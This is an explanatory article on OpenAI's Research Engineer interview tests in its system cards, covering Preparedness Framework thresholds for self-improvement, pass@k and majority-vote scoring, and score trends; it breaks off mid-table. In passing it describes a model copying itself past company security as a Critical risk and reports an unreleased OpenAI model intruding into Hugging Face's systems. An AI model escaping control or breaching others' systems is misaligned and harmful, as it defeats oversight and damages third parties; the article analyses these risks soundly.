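# OpenAI's Research Engineer interview evaluations in its system cards

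## What OpenAI tests with its hiring questions, and why

OpenAI's Research Engineer interview evaluations are two tests that the company made from its own hiring questions and gave to its language models. One has 97 multiple-choice questions on machine learning, and the other has 18 coding problems. Research engineers at an AI company write and run the code that trains new models, and OpenAI used the tests as an early sign of whether a model could help automate that work. It published the scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

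OpenAI was using the interview questions by 12 September 2024, when it published the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The card lists the questions among its tests for catastrophic risk, which come after the training data, the tests for harmful content, invented facts and bias, and the results of two outside testing groups. The charts in that section also include GPT-4o, an earlier model, so September 2024 is best read as the latest possible start date.

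A system card is a company's account of its own product. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. In another o1 card, published on 5 December, OpenAI (2024) mentioned that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested a version of o1 before release, but it did not include their results.

### Why a laboratory tests for its own engineers' skills

The catastrophic-risk part of a card follows the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring severe risks from its models and tying safeguards to risk levels. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from 18 December 2023. It covers cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each of these four categories, OpenAI defined four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and committed to rating its models before safety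 training (pre-mitigation) and after it (post-mitigation). OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

OpenAI's list of risks includes weapons, hacking and propaganda, which a bad actor might pursue with a model's help. It also includes AI research, the company's ordinary business, under Model Autonomy. The concern is that a model able to do this research could start what OpenAI described as an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which an AI system improves itself and becomes better at making further improvements, with gains arriving too suddenly for people to foresee them or react in time. This could happen without anyone misusing the model. The laboratory itself would be using it, and would have strong commercial reasons to continue.

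OpenAI still considers the idea plausible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that he strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to AI systems that increasingly help improve their successors (reported by Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

OpenAI's first levels for Model Autonomy date from 2023. At Low, a model takes single actions on explicit instruction. Medium has two alternative conditions, and the programming one is that a model with basic scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work in steps) can carry out well-specified coding tasks in a standalone or toy repository, a body of code set up for the exercise. High requires a model to carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on production code, the code a company actually uses, amounting to a significant step towards self-improvement.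 OpenAI's example was a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that trains a new model to be better at editing code, using internal tools and documentation.

A model can reach Critical in several ways, such as copying itself out past the company's security. Another is doing AI research with full autonomy, for instance by finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency on its own. OpenAI separated High from Critical because a model at High would speed up AI research immediately, but its improvements might stay bounded, it would not have shown that it could sustain them, and it would still depend on access to computing power. The company called its estimates of all these thresholds speculative, which seems fair because nobody had yet seen a model reach these levels.

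Interview problems are near the bottom of this scale. They are well specified and don't involve a production codebase, so even a perfect score would show at most that a model had some of the knowledge the higher levels require, not that it had reached High. Accordingly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence and assigns the ratings, rated both o1-preview and o1-mini Low for autonomy, although OpenAI wrote in the same system card that frontier models excel at self-contained machine-learning challenges.

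Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the ladder on 15 April 2025. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in the work. It also split up Model Autonomy. AI Self-improvement became its own category, which OpenAI committed to measuring at every release the policy covers. Two other parts of the old category, the abilities to act for a long time without human direction and to survive and replicate, moved to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI said it singled out self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might do harm that nobody could predict or repair. It added that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two abilities.

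The new thresholds are as follows.

- **High:** the model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against what those researchers could do in 2024.
- **Critical:** the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough. The leading one is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging one is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months.

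OpenAI's example of the lagging sign is a generation of progress in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. For High self-improvement, OpenAI lists one specific requirement, security controls of a set standard. It describes High as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

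OpenAI defined its High level in 2023 by a task that a model could do, but the 2025 definition describes a research engineer, the job for which the interview questions screen applicants. Hiring questions are an obvious way to test whether a model resembles a research engineer, but the threshold concerns the model's effect on the output of a whole research staff, which no question bank measures. OpenAI allows for such gaps by splitting its tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a capability, and "deep dives" are slower checks, such as probing by human experts, on whether the proxies can be trusted. The interview tests closely fit the description of a scalable evaluation, since they are easy to repeat on each new model and measure a proxy.

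Version 2 may soon be replaced, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra, a new model that had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The breach was an intrusion by a different, unreleased OpenAI model into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current framework, so the self-improvement thresholds given above were still in force then.

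### The question set

In the September 2024 card, OpenAI said it aimed to measure the models' ability to pass its "Research Engineer interview loop". It created all 115 items from an internal question bank, but the two sets of questions differ in how closely they resemble a real interview. The 97 multiple-choice questions are "derived from OpenAI ML interview topics", which means only that they cover the same subjects. Someone presumably wrote the questions, or at least the answer options, to test models, since interviewers seldom give candidates four answers to choose from.

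The 18 coding problems are the part of the set that most resembles OpenAI's actual interviews. OpenAI described them as self-contained and as matching problems it gives in interviews. According to a note on scoring, the interview's problem statement includes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. Both a candidate and a model can therefore test an answer before submitting it.

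OpenAI labelled the capability under test "Basic short horizon ML expertise", which is a limited claim. "Short horizon" means that a person would finish one of these problems in about an hour. "Basic" presumably means the knowledge that an applicant should have on the first day. The label also distinguishes the interview questions from the two other autonomy tests in the same card. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a model has to repair a fault given its description and the entire code repository. In the "agentic tasks", it works through long jobs at a computer terminal, some of them related to fraud or to acquiring resources. An interview question contains everything the model needs except background knowledge, so there is no repository to search or environment to manage.

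This makes failures easier to interpret. A model that fails one of the 18 problems probably could not do the machine learning or the programming, whereas a failure on a long agentic task may come from a clumsy tool or a lost connection. But the test leaves out the difficulties of working inside a large, unfamiliar system, and the 2023 definition of High is mostly about that kind of work.

### What OpenAI kept back

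The section on the interview tests in the September 2024 card consists of two bar charts, the note on scoring and two paragraphs of comment. OpenAI included no sample question of either type and no score for any group of people who had taken the test. It did not state what share of the problems an applicant has to solve to be hired or to reach the next round. It also did not state how many options each multiple-choice question has, which readers would need to work out the score from blind guessing, or how it chose these questions from its bank.

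Other parts of the same card give more detail. For a test of persuasion, OpenAI quoted an example post, in which a Reddit user argues that guests should take off their shoes, and explained how it collected human replies as a baseline. For a test of laboratory skills, it printed the full prompt of a task about finding the genome sequence of an Ebola strain. For the questions on biological threats, 44 expert evaluators compared the models' answers with those of human experts. OpenAI therefore knew how to compare models with people and was willing to publish the comparison, even on a subject as sensitive as biological weapons.

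OpenAI has decent reasons to keep the questions secret. If they were published, applicants would study them and the company would have to write new ones. The questions would also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores could then reflect memorized answers, a problem known as contamination. Withholding the human results is harder to defend. OpenAI has given these coding problems to applicants, so it should know roughly how many succeed, and it could publish that figure without revealing anything about the problems. It may have no such figure for the multiple-choice questions, if it wrote them for models and never gave them to applicants.

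OpenAI's stated policy did not require it to say more. When it announced version 2 of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. The framework commits OpenAI to disclosing the scope of its testing and its evaluations in each tracked category, but allows it to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. That exception covers a private question bank.

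The missing pass mark is the most serious of these gaps, because OpenAI chose to describe the test in terms of passing. A model that solves three quarters of the problems would be an outstanding candidate on this part of the interview if successful applicants usually solve half, but it would be rejected if they usually solve nearly all. Without the mark that OpenAI's interviewers apply, readers can use the scores to compare models on the same questions, but not to tell whether any model would have passed.

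### The test beside a real interview

At technology companies, an interview loop is a series of separate conversations between a candidate and several staff members. It normally includes coding. Candidates can also expect to discuss past projects, defend the choices they made, and think aloud about a problem that has no agreed answer. A company hiring people to train its models would probably include some discussion of this kind.

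All 115 items in the test set have answers that a computer can check, so OpenAI can reuse the set on each new model. This format leaves out discussion and past work. An interviewer can ask why a candidate chose one approach over another, change the problem halfway through, or offer a hint and see how the candidate uses it, while a unit test checks only whether the code works. An engineer's record of finished projects is evidence that they can stay with a problem for months, and a model's answer to an isolated question provides no comparable evidence.

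Judgement is the most essential part of the job. A good research engineer notices when an experiment is not worth running, or when a result looks too good and probably comes from a bug. Whoever writes a multiple-choice question or a self-contained coding problem has already decided that it is worth asking and has a correct answer, so the model doesn't have to make those judgements.

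## How answers are scored in the two formats

The two interview formats need different scoring methods. On a coding problem, the model writes a program, and grading software runs it against the unit tests. Usually, an attempt counts as a success only if the program passes every test, so a nearly correct program gets no credit.

OpenAI researchers helped make unit tests a standard way to grade code written by models. Some earlier work compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that many different programs can do the same job, so comparing text marks down correct code. They also found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Their own test, HumanEval, consists of 164 short programming problems with unit tests, and they compared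 some of the problems to simple interview questions.

The basic score is pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore usually run several attempts at each problem, calculate the share that pass, and average those shares over all the problems. OpenAI has not published how many attempts it ran on each interview problem.

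### Why OpenAI allowed 128 attempts

In its September 2024 card, OpenAI also reported pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. It did so because the unit tests come with the problem, so a model can check all its programs and submit only one that passes.

Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, benefited much more from extra attempts when unit tests chose which one to submit. The best version that Chen and colleagues trained solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. When it made 100 attempts per problem and the tests picked out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead submitted the program the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

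OpenAI uses pass@1 as its main measure for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, because the model does not see the tests and cannot tell which of its attempts is right. It compared the model to a working software engineer, who has to change code without knowing the correct tests in advance. Somewhat confusingly, the September card also gives models five tries at each repair. In December 2024, OpenAI clarified that the five tries are for producing a usable change to the code at all, and that the score is the average pass rate of the usable changes.

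OpenAI's argument for pass@128 is sound but incomplete, because 128 attempts are a poor imitation of how a candidate works in an interview. A candidate writes one program, sees which test fails and repairs it, whereas a model making separate attempts doesn't use the errors in one to improve the next. Chen and colleagues defended repeated sampling as an approximation of this cycle, which seems reasonable for a model that cannot run code while it works. The method also depends on the quality of the tests. A program can pass a handful of them and still fail on other inputs, and 128 attempts give a model many more chances to produce such a program. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, but OpenAI has given no figure for its interview problems.

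### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

With enough attempts, a weak model can score almost perfectly. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it fails all 128 independent attempts is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%, so it has about a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would still have about a 72% chance of solving it at least once.

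Real tests mix easy and hard problems. Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems that a Codex model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of solving per attempt. Its pass@1 on those three is about 36%. With 128 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the two easier problems and has about a 47% chance of solving the hardest, so its pass@128 is about 82%.

The two scores are more useful together than either is alone. A model that solves every problem half the time would have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@128 of practically 100%. If a model always solved nine of the 18 problems and never solved the other nine, both scores would be 50%. An engineer with good tests might get a lot of work out of the first model, despite its unreliability.

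These sums take the chance of success as known, whereas a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues gave the standard formula for doing so:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the tester collected on a problem, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n without repeats, all failed. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one passed. If fewer than k attempts failed, any choice of k must include a success, so the estimate is 1. The tester calculates this estimate for each problem and averages the results.

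Suppose that one of four attempts passed and the tester wants pass@2. Four attempts make six possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Using the observed pass rate of one quarter in the calculation used above for 128 attempts gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. Chen and colleagues showed that this simpler method gives results that are too low on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k.

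When k is 1, the formula gives the plain pass rate, c/n. When n equals k, it gives 1 if any attempt passed and 0 if none did. This estimate is valid but noisy, so Chen and colleagues collected 200 attempts per problem to measure pass@k for k up to 100. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, still uses the formula. OpenAI did not name its estimator in its account of the interview tests, but it probably used this one, since most of the people who published the formula worked there.

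A model may need different temperature settings to get its best pass@1 and pass@128 scores. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. If OpenAI took pass@1 and pass@128 from the same batch of attempts, at least one of the scores may understate what the model could do.

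In December 2024, OpenAI repeated its reason for using pass@128. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, published in January 2025, omits that explanation, and its text gives the coding result as pass@1. OpenAI did not comment on the change. One plausible reason is that pass@128 approaches 100% while a model is still quite unreliable, and after that it can no longer be used to tell a good model from a better one.

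### Voting on the multiple-choice questions

OpenAI scores the multiple-choice questions with cons@32, short for "consensus", in which the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts as its only answer. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right would be useless, because someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 32 tries more than 99.9% of the time. There are also no unit tests the model could use to choose which answer to submit.

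The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022). They had a model answer each question many times, writing out its reasoning, and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it gave a single answer and always chose the most probable next word. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the score to 74.4%. On ARC-challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, voting raised it from 85.2% to 88.7%. The model needed no extra training or answer key, so a user could do the same.

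Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. Suppose that 13 of 32 answers are right and the other 19 split 7, 6 and 6 among three wrong options. The right answer wins, and the model gets full credit for a question that it answered correctly only 41% of the time. If 15 of the 19 wrong answers instead go to one option, that option wins and the model gets no credit.

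Majority voting can change a score a lot. If a model chooses between two options and picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 32 answers is right about 84% of the time, with a tie in another 7% of cases. If it picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 9% of the time, with ties equally common. A model's cons@32 score is therefore roughly the share of questions on which its most frequent answer is correct. A user who asks each question once may see a higher or lower accuracy, depending on how the model's errors are spread across the questions.

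OpenAI has not explained how it handles ties. Two scores in the September 2024 chart, 73.7% and 76.8%, correspond to 71.5 and 74.5 correct answers out of 97. The half points may come from half credit for a tie between two answers, although OpenAI could also have averaged two runs.

### How far chance can move a score

Each coding problem is worth 5.6 percentage points, and each multiple-choice question about 1. With so few problems, the coding score depends heavily on which ones OpenAI included.

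Treating the questions as a random sample of those OpenAI could have asked gives a rough estimate of a score's uncertainty. The 95% margin of error on a score p from N questions is then about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/N). For a score of 79% on 18 problems, the margin is about ±19 points, so the same model could plausibly score anywhere from 60% to 98% on a different set of 18. For 80% on 97 questions, the margin is about ±8 points.

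These margins are approximate, because OpenAI's questions may not resemble a random sample. The formula also assumes that a model either solves a problem or doesn't, whereas pass@1 allows partial success rates on individual problems. This usually makes scores vary less from one set of problems to another, so ±19 is towards the wide end. The choice of problems adds error only when scores are used to judge ability beyond these 18 problems, but that wider ability is why the interview tests matter.

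Comparisons between models are more precise because every model answers the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers all the scores, so it has less effect on the differences between them. Suppose two models get 78 and 70 of the 97 multiple-choice questions right. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on their 8-point difference would be about ±12 points, and the difference could easily be luck. If they had answered the same set and disagreed on only 12 questions, with the better model right on ten of those and the weaker one right on two, the margin would be about ±7 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could do this calculation for its own models, but outsiders can't because it publishes only totals, not the results for each question.

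With only 18 problems, the difference between two models' scores must be large to be statistically significant, even when both models answer the same questions. Under pass@128, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. If one model solves five problems that another misses, and the reverse never happens, a standard sign test gives a probability of about 6% that coin flips would produce so lopsided a result. The model would have to solve six such problems, a gap of 33 percentage points, to bring that probability below the conventional 5% threshold.

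The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published on 16 April 2025, gives 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI calculated them with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling existing results. For each problem, the software draws at random from the model's recorded attempts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval.

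OpenAI warned that such intervals can be too narrow for very small sets of problems. The method captures chance variation across a model's attempts at the same problems, but not all the variation between problems, which is what the ±19 points describe. OpenAI added that the intervals are least reliable when a model passes nearly all or nearly none of a few attempts. If a model passes all four of its recorded attempts at a problem, every bootstrap redraw also contains four passes, as if success on that problem were certain. Yet a model with an 80% chance of passing each attempt would pass all four about 41% of the time.

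## Scores from GPT-4o to o3, and the end of the series

The scores below come from six system cards that OpenAI published between September 2024 and April 2025. Its models improved by about 20 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions before levelling off at around 80%, but kept improving on the coding problems until they scored close to 100%. OpenAI put most of its results in bar charts and labelled only some of the bars, so the table includes only the numbers it printed.

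| Card | Model and version | Multiple choice (cons@32) | Coding (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 59.8% | not stated |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 73.7% | not stated |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, post-mitigation | 77.3% | not stated |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 80.4% | not stated (15 points above GPT-4o) |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, post-mitigation | 76.8% | not stated |
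| December 2024 | o1, post-mitigation | 18 points above GPT-4o (80% in the GPT-4.5 card) | not stated (10 points above GPT-4o) |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, post-mitigation | same as o1 (80% in the GPT-4.5 card) | 92% |
| February 2025 | deep research, post-mitigation, with browsing | 78% | 79% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 80%, both pre- and post-mitigation | 79% |
| April 2025 | o3, launch candidate | not stated (similar to o1) | not stated ("near-perfect") |
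| April 2025 | o4-mini, launch candidate | not stated (similar to o1) | not stated ("near-perfect") |

### The first gains

In September 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the baseline for its new reasoning models. GPT-4o got 58 of the 97 multiple-choice questions right, while the best of the new versions, o1-preview before safety training, got 78. The smaller and faster o1-mini scored nearly as high, and among the versions with safety training it scored slightly higher than o1-preview.

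The only coding result OpenAI described in words is that o1-preview (pre-mitigation) scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, equivalent to 2.7 of the 18 problems. The text gives neither model's score, so readers can't tell from it whether o1-preview solved nearly all the problems or still failed many of them.

In December, OpenAI wrote that o1 beat GPT-4o "by 18%" on multiple choice and 10% on coding. The first figure must mean percentage points, because a relative gain of 18% over GPT-4o's September score of 59.8% would put o1 at about 71%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card the following February gave o1's score as 80%. Adding 18 points to 59.8% still gives only 77.8%. Perhaps GPT-4o's score had risen to about 62% by December, or perhaps OpenAI later retested o1 and got a better result.

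After safety training, o1 led GPT-4o by 18 points on multiple choice, and o1-preview led it by 17. The larger 21-point lead reported in September was for o1-preview before safety training, so it does not show that the lead shrank by December, when OpenAI reported o1's results. On coding, o1 led GPT-4o by 10 points after safety training, and o1-preview led it by 15 before safety training. Whether the coding lead shrank is unclear, because OpenAI did not state o1-preview's lead after safety training.

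### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI ran the catastrophic-risk tests, including the interview questions, on what it called a "near-final" o1 model, and warned that the version in use might score differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained that the tests in the o1 system card were largely not run on the version OpenAI had released.

The complaint matters for the interview scores only if late changes to a model can affect its results, and they evidently can. The safety-trained o1-preview that OpenAI tested for its September card was also near-final, and OpenAI printed the finished model's scores as well for a few tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the near-final model scored 28.4% and the finished one 41.4%. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, the score rose from 73.1% to 81%. OpenAI said it had noted such improvements where appropriate,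 and it noted none for the interview questions. Either the finished o1-preview did no better on them or OpenAI did not run them again.

The SWE-bench Verified score for o1 also changed, from 40.9% in the December card to 48% in OpenAI's January card for o3-mini. Either a later version of o1 or a change in how OpenAI ran the test would explain the difference. On the interview questions, the possible discrepancy is only about 2 points, between 77.8% and 80%.

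OpenAI disclosed that the o1 model it tested was near-final, and companies that test before release often test unfinished models. Still, OpenAI could easily have run the interview questions again on the released o1 and published both scores. It was more precise about o3-mini in January, when it wrote that the post-mitigation model it tested was the final version as of 31 January 2025 unless otherwise specified, and named the exceptions, such as two of the persuasion tests.

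### Coding reaches its ceiling

OpenAI reported that the final version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 92% on the coding problems at pass@1. That was less than one and a half problems short of a perfect score, so by the end of January the test could show almost no further improvement.

The two models in the February cards scored lower. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, got 79% on coding, which OpenAI noted was below o3-mini. GPT-4.5, a general model that answers without a long chain of reasoning first, tied with deep research. OpenAI did not name the metric beside either figure, but it was almost certainly pass@1, because a pass@128 score normally corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, and 79% of the 18 problems is 14.2.

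OpenAI was releasing different kinds of model in quick succession, and a later release was not always a better version of the one before, so these lower scores don't mean that its models got worse at coding between January and February. The 13-point gap also amounts to only 2.3 problems, too few to conclude much about the models' ability on other questions.

The scores seem to have had little influence on OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for Model Autonomy and GPT-4.5 Low, although the two had the same coding score and were 2 points apart on multiple choice. Deep research got its Medium rating because of its performance on SWE-bench Verified, the same reason OpenAI had given for rating o3-mini Medium.

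In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini (the versions it intended to release) all had "near-perfect" scores on the coding problems, and added, "It seems this evaluation is saturated." The text contains no percentages. A model that always solved 17 of the 18 problems and always failed the other would score 94.4%, so "near-perfect" presumably means that the models failed no more than about 1 in 18 attempts.

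OpenAI's sentence about saturation comes directly after the coding result, so it is best read as applying only to the coding half of the test. OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini performed well on the multiple-choice half and that all its models since o1 had scored similarly on it.

### Why multiple choice stopped near 80%

By February 2025, OpenAI had reported scores of 80% on the multiple-choice questions for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, or about 78 correct answers out of 97. o1-preview had reached the same score before safety training the previous September, and OpenAI stated no higher score later. Coding scores, meanwhile, were approaching the maximum.

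OpenAI noted the similarity in both February cards and in April, but did not explain it. Because OpenAI publishes only total scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the models all missed the same questions.

Faulty questions are one possible cause. If the answer key is wrong, a model that chooses the right answer will lose the mark, however capable it is. The coding problems are less likely to have such faults, because interviewers would probably notice if good candidates kept failing a faulty problem. If OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions only for models, mistakes in them could go unnoticed for much longer.

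OpenAI has found grading errors in another in-house test, OpenAI PRs, which measures whether a model can reproduce code changes made by the company's staff. It corrected the grading of a minority of the tasks and estimated that this might raise earlier models' scores by 1 to 5 points. An error of that size in the interview questions would explain some of the missing 20 points, but not most of them.

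Ambiguous questions would have to be very common to account for the rest. If each ambiguous question has two defensible answers and a model's choice matches the key half the time, about 38 of the 97 questions would have to be ambiguous for ambiguity alone to explain 19 misses. That would be remarkably careless test writing. Wrong answer keys would lower the score more per question, but 19 of them would also be careless.

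The models may instead lack some of the knowledge that the questions require, though the September results suggest that a shortage of general knowledge is not the problem. OpenAI reported that o1-mini answered 7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, while GPT-4o answered 38% correctly. Yet o1-mini beat GPT-4o by more than 17 points on the interview questions.

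A gap in specialised knowledge is more plausible. Some of what a research engineer knows about training large models comes from experience, and companies don't publish all of it. If 19 questions depend on such knowledge, models trained mainly on public text might miss them all, and a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning wouldn't necessarily help. But o3-mini and GPT-4.5 are very different models, so it would be a little surprising if their gaps were exactly the same size.

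The voting rule can hide progress on a question until the right answer becomes the model's most common one. The score then goes up, so the rule can't create a ceiling by itself. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to each of the 19 remaining questions 5% of the time, and its successor does so 40% of the time but still chooses one particular wrong answer more often. Both models would score 80% under cons@32, although their accuracy on single answers would differ by almost 7 points over the whole set.

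Some combination of these causes is likely. Bad answer keys would best explain why such different models stopped at the same level, but the number of bad keys needed is uncomfortably large, and gaps in specialised knowledge could easily explain the rest. OpenAI could investigate this with little effort by checking whether the models give the same "wrong" answer to the questions they all miss, which would strongly suggest that the key is at fault.

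### Comparisons to avoid

The scores don't form a consistent series, because OpenAI changed several things along the way. The most confusing change was in the meaning of "pre-mitigation". In 2024, OpenAI used the term for research versions of a model that lacked the additional safety training. In January 2025, OpenAI described its pre-mitigation models as actively trained to be helpful even when a request was unsafe. In April, OpenAI compared "helpful-only" models with launch candidates instead. Pre-mitigation scores from September 2024 and from 2025 may therefore come from models prepared differently.

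Safety training seems to make little difference to scores on these questions, which give a model no obvious reason to refuse. In September, o1-mini gained 3.6 points after safety training and o1-preview lost 3.6. GPT-4.5 scored 80% both before and after. The September differences probably reflect chance or other changes between the versions, so they are not good evidence that safety training affects a model's machine learning ability.

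The GPT-4o baseline may also have changed between the September and December cards. In a note to the December persuasion tests, OpenAI said results might differ from September's because it had switched to the latest GPT-4o in use and to the final version of o1-preview. It did not repeat this note beside the interview scores. If the same switch applied there, o1-preview's 15-point coding lead and o1's 10-point lead were measured against different versions of GPT-4o, so the difference between the two leads is not meaningful.

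The deep research scores in the table come from a version with web access, which the earlier models did not have. OpenAI reported that browsing added 2 points on multiple choice, so the score without it was about 76%. On coding, deep research scored 79% with browsing and higher without it, but OpenAI showed the size of that difference only in a chart. GPT-4.5 also scored 79% on coding, but OpenAI mentioned no browsing for that model.

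OpenAI may not have tested all the models in a chart under the same conditions. For its hacking challenges, it acknowledged that it had copied older models' scores from previous cards, although it had since updated some of the challenges. It is unclear whether it also copied older scores for the interview questions.

The most reliable comparisons are those OpenAI made within one card between models at the same stage. On these 97 questions, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o1-preview scored 76.8% after safety training, an improvement too large to attribute to a few lucky answers. OpenAI reported 80% for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in a single sentence, which is good evidence of a plateau. The coding scores support the rougher conclusion that OpenAI's best models went from leaving some problems unsolved to solving nearly all of them within about seven months.

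### The test disappears

The interview questions no longer appear in the contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card from December 2025, so OpenAI dropped the test within eight months of the o3 and o4-mini card. It continued to track AI Self-improvement with other tests.

OpenAI's remark in April implied the most likely reason for ending the series. If every new model solves almost all 18 coding problems, another score adds very little information. Scores on the multiple-choice half could in theory still have risen by 20 points, but they had been roughly the same for every model since o1, so that half was no better at distinguishing models.

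Saturation does not always lead OpenAI to retire a test. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that its long-form questions on biological threats were reaching "a point of saturation", but it ran them again in April and made much the same comment. The computation required is unlikely to explain why OpenAI treated the interview questions differently. Voting on all 97 multiple-choice questions takes 3,104 short answers per model, which is much less work than tests where a model uses a computer for hours.

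## Whether passing the interview shows ability to do research

OpenAI never claimed that passing the interview shows a model can do research. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) wrote that an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, so a strong interview score "does not necessarily imply" that a model can handle longer work. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini.

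Longer projects are harder because mistakes accumulate. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. Someone who gets each hour's work right 99% of the time, and never fixes anything, would finish a project of that length without a mistake only about 20% of the time. Real researchers probably make mistakes more often than that, but they still finish projects because they notice and fix them. An hour-long problem with unit tests barely exercises this ability, since a failing test shows at once that the code is wrong.

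### Why an interview works better for people

Employers have a similar problem, because they see an applicant for a few hours and have to predict years of work. Psychologists measure the accuracy of these predictions by correlating applicants' scores with later ratings of their job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-analysed decades of such research and estimated an average correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions. OpenAI's two tests look more like two other methods in the study, job knowledge tests (0.40) and work samples (0.33), in which applicants do a small piece of the job. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance, so a coding problem is a modest predictor even for human engineers.

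The interview helps predict research ability partly because, in people, the skills it tests usually come with others it doesn't test. Someone who can write and debug a small neural network in an hour has probably spent years on projects and learned to plan, read other people's code and ask for help. Some abilities, such as remembering what one did a few days ago, are so common that no interviewer would think to check them.

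A model learns the tested skill differently from a person, by training on enormous amounts of code and many solved problems, and it may not learn the untested skills along the way. The correlations that psychologists found in people therefore don't apply to models. Tested and untested skills might still be correlated in models, and OpenAI's system cards contain some of the data needed to check.

### How the same models did on longer tasks

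OpenAI PRs is the closest comparison, because its tasks come from the job that the interview screens for. Each task is based on a real pull request by an OpenAI employee. The model gets the company's code from before the change and a written description of the task, then edits the files using command-line tools and Python. The attempt succeeds only if the new code passes a set of automated tests that the model has not seen.

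The table also includes PaperBench, in which a model must reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The model has to understand each paper, write the code from scratch and run the experiments. OpenAI graded this work against rubrics with 8,316 items, so a model gets credit for partial success.

| Model | Interview coding | OpenAI PRs | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
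| o1 | below o3-mini | not stated | 23% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 0% | not stated |
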